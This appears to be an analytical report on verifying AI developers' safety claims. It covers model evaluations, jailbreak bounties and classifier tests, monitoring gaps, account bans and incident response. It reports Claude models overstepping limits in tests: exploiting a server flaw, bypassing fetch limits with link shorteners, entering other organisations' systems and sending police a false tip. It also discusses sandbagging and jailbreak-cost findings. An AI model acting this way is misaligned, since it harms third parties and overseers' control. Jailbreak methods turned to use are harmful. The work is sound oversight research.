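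Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the major AI companies could repeat this work, so outside assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments. The review improved the test, but the assessors still relied on OpenAI's evidence. The weights are now public, so any group with enough money and skill can run its own version of the test.

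With white-box access, an evaluator could also look for signs of hidden knowledge in the model's internal activity. OpenAI doesn't list white-box access among the kinds it gave for GPT-5.

### Short windows and moving checkpoints

Evaluators often get a model only shortly before its release. METR received GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025 and described its work as preliminary. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested that model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November.

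AISI could fit twelve runs into four days only by running several at once. This works when the range is ready and the model succeeds. If the model had failed, staff would have had to read the transcripts, work out what had gone wrong, improve the prompts or tools, and start again. With runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, four days allow two rounds at most. A short window therefore weakens a finding that a model can't do something much more than it weakens a finding that it can.

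The model may also change after the test. For GPT-4.5, METR had an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer checkpoint that did better. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, chance could explain the difference on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result matters more here, because anyone who had concluded from the earlier test that the model couldn't complete it would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint.

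Longer access or a second test on the final version would help with both problems. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. METR still has to trust that the two differ only in their safeguards.

### What evaluators still take from the developer

What a test result means depends partly on facts about training that the test can't reveal. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the OpenAI assertions that its conclusions depended on. OpenAI had said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. If that were false, the scores might be too low. OpenAI had also said that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces. If it had, the check for sandbagging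 would lose much of its value.

Here a capability test comes closest to having the same problem as operational claims. Asking a model questions can't establish how OpenAI trained it, so an outsider would need the training records. By the definition used earlier, METR's finding is still verification against somebody who doubts the score, but not against somebody who suspects OpenAI trained the model to fail.

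OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. It offers them payment that does not depend on the results, and some decline it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it takes free access and tokens from companies.

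METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can judge published reports, but they can't tell whether a company has blocked others.

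In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, this restriction is tighter for the most informative tests. One excerpt makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential. Another exempts noncommercial research on the public version. An evaluator under terms like these could publish freely about the model with its safeguards on, but would need approval to publish about a version without them, even though that version gives better evidence of what the model can do.

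Evaluators avoid most of these limits when a developer publishes the weights. Three of the fifteen entries on METR's list of model evaluations involved no cooperation from the company. All three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had released the weights. For those models, METR could choose its own dates and publish without approval.

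## Testing how well classifiers resist attack

When a developer says its classifiers resist determined attackers, outsiders can test the claim by attacking the classifiers. The result covers only the version they attacked and the attacks they had time to try. A real attacker needs only one working method and has no reason to disclose it.

### Four measures of resistance

The simplest measure is the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that a classifier misses. SecureBio's set, BioTIER, has 542 biology prompts in three tiers: topics the group thinks developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and benign biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, according to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Between 6 October and 5 November, most scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering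 about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%. A score from launch day can therefore go out of date quickly. A fixed set also doesn't test how well a classifier resists a person who changes their approach after being blocked.

Testers also need to count wrongful refusals, because a classifier could catch every attack by blocking everything. Developers often report the share of ordinary traffic that the classifier blocks. Very few customers are building weapons, so most of those blocks are presumably mistakes, but some are deliberate. Anthropic said it would block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, until it could better limit such work to people it knows to be legitimate. Penetration testers would call these blocks wrongful refusals, even though Anthropic intends them.

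A third measure is the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This reflects a real attack more closely because the expert learns from each failure. But the result depends heavily on which expert the tester hires and what that person already knows about similar systems.

Finally, a developer can offer a bounty to anyone who breaks the system. A bounty attracts more people and ideas than a small team has, but an unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret. It may be that nobody could break the system, or that the people who could thought the reward was too small.

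### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had language models generate training examples from it. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

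Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to a bounty programme, in which about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

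None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The questions varied a lot in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest, and only four answered the hardest. A tester who had picked ten questions like the easiest might have reported that the system was much weaker.

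The apparent universal jailbreak in one report came from an implementation error. The system sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. An attacker would have received that text even though the classifier had worked, which is a good reason to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

A more basic problem with the prototype was that it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, this time for chemical weapons only, and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't seen in training, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

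These are good results, but they come from two different systems. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was too restrictive to sell. The practical version had a low refusal rate but had been tested only against automated attacks.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge. Its post announcing the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

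Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated the accounts that kept setting them off. Both points seem right, but keeping the classifiers fixed also made the challenge a clear test of that version, which participants broke within a week.

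### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports new weaknesses in the 2025 design and presents three replacements. All three assess the answer together with the request. In the final version, a detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

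The researchers invited people to attack each system and counted the "high-risk" attacks, meaning those that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
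| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none of them got answers to all eight questions. In a month-long trial on Claude's real traffic, it refused one request in 2,000. It needs 3.5% of the computing power that the 2025 design did.

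The final version has the lowest rate of finds in the table, but that rate is based on a single find. If the final version were as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and the systems protected different models. The three newer designs together look better than the old one, but the table doesn't show which of the three is best.

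A footnote about the two-stage system is more informative than any of these rates. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone who knew only the bounty result would have been too confident in the system.

### What government and independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with AI companies to test their safeguards, with its staff acting as attackers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

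AISI compared how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted attempts to get help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The time needed rose roughly fortyfold, but the comparison covers only two systems and one kind of request. AISI also notes that its measure doesn't cover whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

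Protection also varies widely by topic. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. More capable models weren't much better protected. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. An outsider therefore can't assume that a capable model has good safeguards, or that a model with good biological safeguards also has good cyber safeguards.

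FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the newest comparison across developers, measures cost instead of time. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, attacked four models under the same conditions with an automated toolkit. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

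FAR.AI says this isn't "a certificate of safety". The prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten. Even $14,000 isn't a large sum for an organised group. The comparison between models is more useful than the prices, because every model faced the same attacks.

Two days earlier, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) had reported attack success rates of up to 88% on major chatbots. Both results could be correct, because a chatbot can reveal some information about biological weapons without having a universal jailbreak. Testers also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI would count an attack that got answers to seven of eight questions as universal, but Anthropic's challenge required all eight.

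### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose an evaluator sends 300 dangerous requests and the classifier blocks all of them. A general form of the calculation used earlier for OpenAI's 99.9% figure gives an upper limit on the miss rate. If each of *n* requests independently has the same chance *p* of getting through, and all are blocked, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5%. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 blocked requests, the upper limit is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence.

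The calculation depends on two assumptions, and attackers break both. Suppose a classifier misses one in every 10,000 ways of phrasing a request. A tester who tries 300 phrasings at random will see no misses about 97% of the time. An attacker changes the request after each block and tries again, rather than picking phrasings at random. If they eventually find one that works, they can keep using it, and from then on the classifier's miss rate for that attacker may be close to 100%. The tester's limit of 1% was correct for random phrasings but is of little use for estimating how often this attacker will succeed.

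The limit also applies only to the kind of request tested. If all 300 trials were about viruses, the limit doesn't cover requests about nerve agents. Even within one subject, the ten questions in the first Anthropic bounty differed widely in how often people got an answer.

Participants in that bounty made a very large number of attempts, but one person's attempts build on each other, so it is safer to count each person as one trial. None of the roughly 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. By the 3/*n* rule, at most about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort. In the later challenge, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found one, which is well below that limit, although the system was probably a different version.

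At a success rate of 0.3% per person, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 people like these would succeed in attacking the system. That person could then share the method with the others.

Measuring resistance in hours of expert testing accounts better for attackers who adapt, since the experts adapt too, but no similar formula turns those hours into a limit. A team that fails for 40 hours can't calculate what would happen in 400. Cunningham and colleagues report that finding a universal jailbreak took 27 hours on average for the 2025 design and 100 hours for the single classifier, where testers found only one.

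### Whether the results support a release

The case of Fable 5 shows how much people can disagree about results like these. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

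SC Media, citing the card, reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing. The testing company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get an older model with the same safeguards to produce ransomware, and failed. The 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below 0.15% if the 2,000 private submissions were independent and typical of real attacks, but they were probably neither independent nor typical.

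Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

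Anthropic thinks the bypass was minor. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same code. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still hasn't reached anything dangerous. An outsider with the Amazon report could check much of this by giving the same tasks to the other models, which makes it a better argument than one about attackers' likely behaviour. The argument doesn't show that the same method would have failed on more dangerous requests, though Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5.

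Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure would take about 300 independent trials even if the classifier blocked every attempt, and Anthropic doesn't say how many trials it ran. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, two parts of the same government apparently reacted very differently to the same safeguards.

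Anthropic has since loosened its safeguards as well. In August it cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That may have been a sensible tradeoff, but tests of the June safeguards don't show how well the August ones resist attack.

This episode reflects a more general disagreement about how to estimate the risk of harm from the difficulty of an attack, which Shah and colleagues said still needs research. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a weapons project as a series of steps, each with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, a figure based on their most successful participant. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its assumption of independence is probably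 too optimistic, because a method that works on one step may well work on the next. An attacker who gets stuck could also try another company's AI model, perhaps one that costs $58 to break.

Developers reply that nobody should judge the whole system by one number. Anthropic relies on several layers of protection and doesn't expect any of them to be perfect. Layers appear to help. On a sample of requests from the 2025 bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only refusal training, 2% with a classifier on requests, and 0.5% with another on answers.

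How much layered classifiers help depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but up to 5% if the same attacks fool both. Cunningham and colleagues found that two similar classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, while a detector that reads the model's internal activity made more independent mistakes. So outsiders can't reliably calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the published rates for separate layers. They need to attack the layers together, as some of the Fable 5 testers did.

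The other part of the reply is rapid repair, since Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks and wants to find and fix the serious ones first. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale would improve on asking only whether a jailbreak is universal, and outside testers could use it too.

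AISI makes a related but more modest argument that strong safeguards on the best models can delay misuse and give society time to prepare, even if they can't prevent all of it. The published tests support that conclusion fairly well, at least for biological misuse of the best-defended models. They give much weaker support to the claim that the developer will notice a successful attack in time to stop it. Anthropic had a replacement classifier for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order, but it was responding to researchers who had written up what they did. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret, how quickly the company can fix it depends on the company's own monitoring, which a bounty doesn't test.

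## Claims about live traffic, account bans and incident response

A developer that expects to catch people who get past its classifiers relies on four operational claims: that the classifier misses few of the dangerous requests real customers send, that monitoring covers all the traffic, that banned users stay out, and that staff stop an incident soon after it begins. The developer holds most of the data needed to establish these claims. Even an honest developer can be wrong about them, usually because its records leave out the failures.

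### The miss rate on real traffic

Even a developer that stores every request can only estimate what share of harmful requests its classifier misses, because nobody has labelled the requests and the classifier treated the ones it missed as harmless.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them dangerous. Its filter blocks nine of the dangerous requests, a miss rate of 10%, and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 a day. The developer sees about 10,009 blocks, compared with about 10,000 if the filter had missed every dangerous request. Chance alone would typically move the daily number of wrongful blocks by about 100, so the developer can learn almost nothing about misses from the total. Staff who read every block would find the nine real attempts, which would help them ban the right accounts, but they still wouldn't know whether the filter had missed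 one request or a hundred.

To find dangerous requests that a filter missed, an auditor has to read requests that it let through. If the filter missed one of the ten dangerous requests, a random sample of 10,000 passed requests has about a 0.1% chance of including it. If the filter missed all ten, the chance of including at least one is still only about 1%. The auditor would therefore find nothing 99.9% of the time with the good filter and 99% of the time with the useless one. An auditor who initially thought the two equally likely would, after a clean sample, put the probability of the good filter at 50.2%.

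A much larger sample helps. If the auditor reads 10,000 passed requests every day for a year, a useless filter has only about a 3% chance of producing a clean record, against 69% for the good one. But the auditor would have to read 3.65 million requests. An AI model could do most of the reading, though it would have its own miss rate, and a request disguised well enough to get past the filter might also get past the model.

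The developer can also estimate the live filter's miss rate by comparing the filter with a slower offline monitor. If the monitor finds 20 dangerous requests in two weeks, and the filter had already blocked 18 of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%. This assumes that the requests the monitor finds are typical of all the dangerous ones. If both detectors overlook the same disguises, neither number includes the disguised requests, and the true miss rate is higher, possibly much higher, even if the developer publishes the 10% in good faith.

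Outsiders can't check even this estimate without the transcripts. Developers have a decent reason not to share them, since nearly all of them are harmless customers' private conversations.

### What seeded requests add

Unannounced test requests can reveal omissions in a log. They also make up for the shortage of known dangerous examples, because an evaluator who adds them to real traffic knows exactly how many to look for. If there are 100, a filter that stops 90% of them should let about ten through. If the filter stops all 100, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on the miss rate for requests of that kind.

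The evaluator can also follow each request after the filter has handled it, checking whether it was logged, whether a reviewer saw the alert and how many hours later, and whether anybody banned the account. A seeding exercise can therefore produce some evidence on all four operational claims. The evaluator needs the developer's records to check the internal steps, but the developer no longer chooses which cases to show.

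The result depends on how closely the seeds resemble real dangerous requests. The evaluator writes the seeds, and real attackers may phrase their requests differently or keep changing them. The evaluator could copy real attempts that the developer has caught, but the developer's systems can already recognise those. Seeding also doesn't show how many real dangerous requests arrive. A 10% miss rate lets through one request a day in the example above, but would let through 100 if there were 1,000 dangerous requests a day.

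Seeds also test only the route used to submit them. An evaluator who uses ordinary API accounts learns nothing about customers the developer exempts from filtering, or about contractors who reach the model another way.

### Whether monitoring reaches all the traffic

OpenAI states that its protections cover 100% of ChatGPT agent's production traffic. To verify this, an auditor would need a complete list of the routes to the model. For each route, they would compare the number of answers the model produced with the number of classifier verdicts on record. A large difference would reveal a gap in coverage. OpenAI and any cloud companies that host the model hold nearly all of these counts. Outsiders can only check that the classifier responds on the routes open to them.

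Listing the routes is probably harder than comparing the counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biological weapons classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

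Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers it thinks its models pose. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. The company thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

The bounties and public challenges could not have found this gap, because participants attacked versions of the service that had classifiers. Comparing answers with verdicts on the feedback platforms should have exposed it quickly, but only if Anthropic had thought to look there. In its previous Risk Report, published in February while the gap was open, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from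 very low to low.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Searching every message is much better than sampling, and Anthropic's view that the gap very probably did no harm seems reasonable. But that view relies on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous conversations, and no outsider has repeated the search.

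Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it think there were more likely to be other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that this was the right worry. If thezvi heard that somebody had got past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

Logs are useful only if someone searches the right ones. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed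 a set of them. Staff found that set in August while assembling files to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These were its own tests, which should be easier to keep track of than customer traffic. Anthropic also seems to have found the fourth incident partly by luck, because an outside evaluator was due to receive the files.

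### Account bans and the accounts that replace them

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The increase could mean that more people were misusing Claude, that Anthropic had become better at catching them, or that a few operators were creating accounts in bulk. The company doesn't publish its total number of accounts, so outsiders can't calculate what share it banned. It would be more useful to know what share of the accounts that deserved a ban received one, but the total wouldn't show that.

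Users appealed against 398,000 bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 of them, or about 11%, so it clearly bans some people by mistake. The 11% can't be applied to the other bans, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and people who appeal are probably more likely than most banned users to be innocent. Appeals provide no information about misusers who kept their accounts.

To establish that bans work, an evaluator would need records of each decision to ban, when access ended, and any evidence connecting the banned account to later ones, such as a payment card, a device or a pattern of use. The developer has most of this information, and payment companies, identity-check providers and cloud platforms have some. Outsiders can try to open an account after a ban or check what resellers offer.

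In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It attributed to them over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

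Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that had seen the same actors. It also matched the timing of MiniMax's activity to MiniMax's public product plans, the only part of this evidence that readers could check.

The number of accounts banned is a poor measure of enforcement, because a campaign that uses fewer accounts can involve more exchanges. According to a news report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges in a later campaign, between May and July 2026, to operators linked to Alibaba, who used over 3,500 accounts. That is about a seventh as many accounts as in the February disclosure but nine times as many exchanges.

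Customers of resellers could have other aims, such as cyberattacks. If a government agency investigating attacks found that some attackers were using resold access and warned the public, its warning would show that developers miss some of these accounts, but not what share, because the agency can't tell how many the developers had already closed.

Even an honest developer could easily overestimate how effective its enforcement is. It may count a ban as a success because the account goes quiet, while the same person continues through a reseller. Anthropic recognised the distillers by the enormous volume and repetition of their requests. But someone who wants help with one weapon might send only a few hundred requests, and a reseller would mix them with other people's requests.

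### How quickly a company responds

Any measure of response time depends on its starting point, which could be when the misuse begins, when the developer's systems first record a sign of it, or when a staff member notices it. Usually only the developer can supply the last two dates, and it may have to reconstruct the first from logs.

The reported length of an incident depends heavily on whether it is measured from the start of the misuse or from its discovery. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that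 block biological weapons requests. Anthropic disclosed both the response time and the length of the exposure. A company that published only the response time would be accurate but would mislead readers about how long the misuse had gone on.

Average response times also leave out incidents that a company never discovers. If a company takes one day to contain each of nine incidents and never discovers a tenth, its average is one day. The average can fall because the company responds faster or because it misses incidents that would have taken longer to contain.

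Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described several ways Claude had acted on real systems when it shouldn't have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, and withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible, but it means readers can't check most of the cases.

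Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

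In this case, Anthropic ran the test, owned the model and presumably had the transcript all along, and nobody was trying to hide anything from it. A customer who disguises their requests would probably be harder to notice.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier should make some incidents much shorter, but it might not have caught the police tip, because that task was supposed to involve real web pages.

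### A safety case for safeguards, premise by premise

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine claims like these into one argument. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In their example, a model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and its developer wants to show that safeguards keep the extra risk below a threshold. Each novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

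The developer gives a red team a set of dangerous requests and records how long each member takes to get useful answers. It then converts those times into an estimate of harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the average damage if one succeeds (*D*), how long people are willing to keep trying (the distribution *f*(*t*)), and the probability of success after spending time *t*, written *p*(*t*). The expected harm in a year is then

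*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Safeguards reduce this risk by making every attempt slower. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and would send 10 requests a day. With an unguarded model, this would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same probability of success, and many people will have given up by then. To find how much risk the guarded model adds, the developer takes the harm it expects with that model available and subtracts the harm it would expect without it.

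The argument depends on the premises below. Clymer and colleagues don't sort them by who can check them, so the second and third columns are a judgment based on the evidence each premise needs.

| Premise | Can an outsider test it? | What the company would need to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The model could raise this risk too far only by helping novices in one particular way | Largely, by rerunning capability tests | A version without safeguards |
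| The developer corrects a deployment within a month of identifying too much risk | No | Dated incident records |
| The test requests represent what misusers would ask | Largely, using independent experts | The test set, and ideally real attempts |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | Only on routes the outsider can use | Configuration records |
| Red team members are more able than novices, with enough resources and motivation | Yes, by hiring another team | Terms on which the first team worked |
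| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Partly, by comparing the two | Live transcripts |
| The estimate of how much bans slow people down is not too high | Partly, by trying to get new accounts | Ban records and links between accounts |
| The risk model doesn't underestimate current harm | Yes, by challenging its assumptions | The experts' estimates |
| Risk would stay acceptable for at least a month if the safeguards suddenly failed | Yes, by rerunning the simulation | The settings it used |
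| Forecast risk for the next month is below the threshold | Only the arithmetic | The latest test results |
| The safeguards stay in place | Only on routes the outsider can use | Logs and records of changes |

Outsiders are best able to check the premises about how the developer designed its tests and calculations, and least able to check those about what it does after release. For the latter, Clymer and colleagues mostly cite the developer's written policies. Those policies are evidence that the developer has a plan, which is roughly what an accountant would examine in a Type I report.

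Clymer and colleagues test account bans and identity checks separately from the other safeguards. If the developer kept banning its red team, the team would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. So in the main test, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. The penalty is based on how long a second red team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes two days and a tester would have lost 15 accounts, the developer adds 30 days.

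This makes bans unusually easy for outsiders to test, because they could run the second exercise themselves. Experts have to adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally use, such as identity theft. The adjustment could be very large, because a customer of a proxy network with 20,000 accounts may lose almost no time when one closes. Some attackers don't need an account of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that stole AI API keys from its victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stricter identity checks presumably wouldn't have prevented this, because the key's owner would already have passed them.

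Clymer and colleagues say the developer needs to run the ban test only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems too optimistic, since the price of resold access can fall while the checks stay the same.

In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, somebody discovers a universal jailbreak and the risk crosses the threshold three months later. A developer that needs one month for repairs therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want the developer's red team to keep searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks throughout the deployment. This is a good way to find jailbreaks that people share or sell, but a weaker way to find one that an attacker keeps private. The red team might also never look at a gap like the one in Anthropic's feedback platforms.

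Some misuse is also far too quick for a monthly limit. In one cyberattack that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for such threats and leave the question open. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is better than no model.

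The premise that the safeguards stay in place has less support than almost any other. The developer points to its own procedures and argues that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. But at Anthropic, an internal setting removed them, and the company didn't notice for eleven months. The premise would have stronger support if there were a record of seeded requests on every route and alerts whenever the model produced answers that no classifier had scored.

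### What victims, police and threat researchers can reveal

Outsiders sometimes hold records that the developer didn't write. After Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, the police found it on their system and confirmed that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. This is good independent evidence that the tip existed and did little harm. But the police had held that evidence since July without knowing it, and even if they had read the tip, they might not have guessed that an AI model wrote it.

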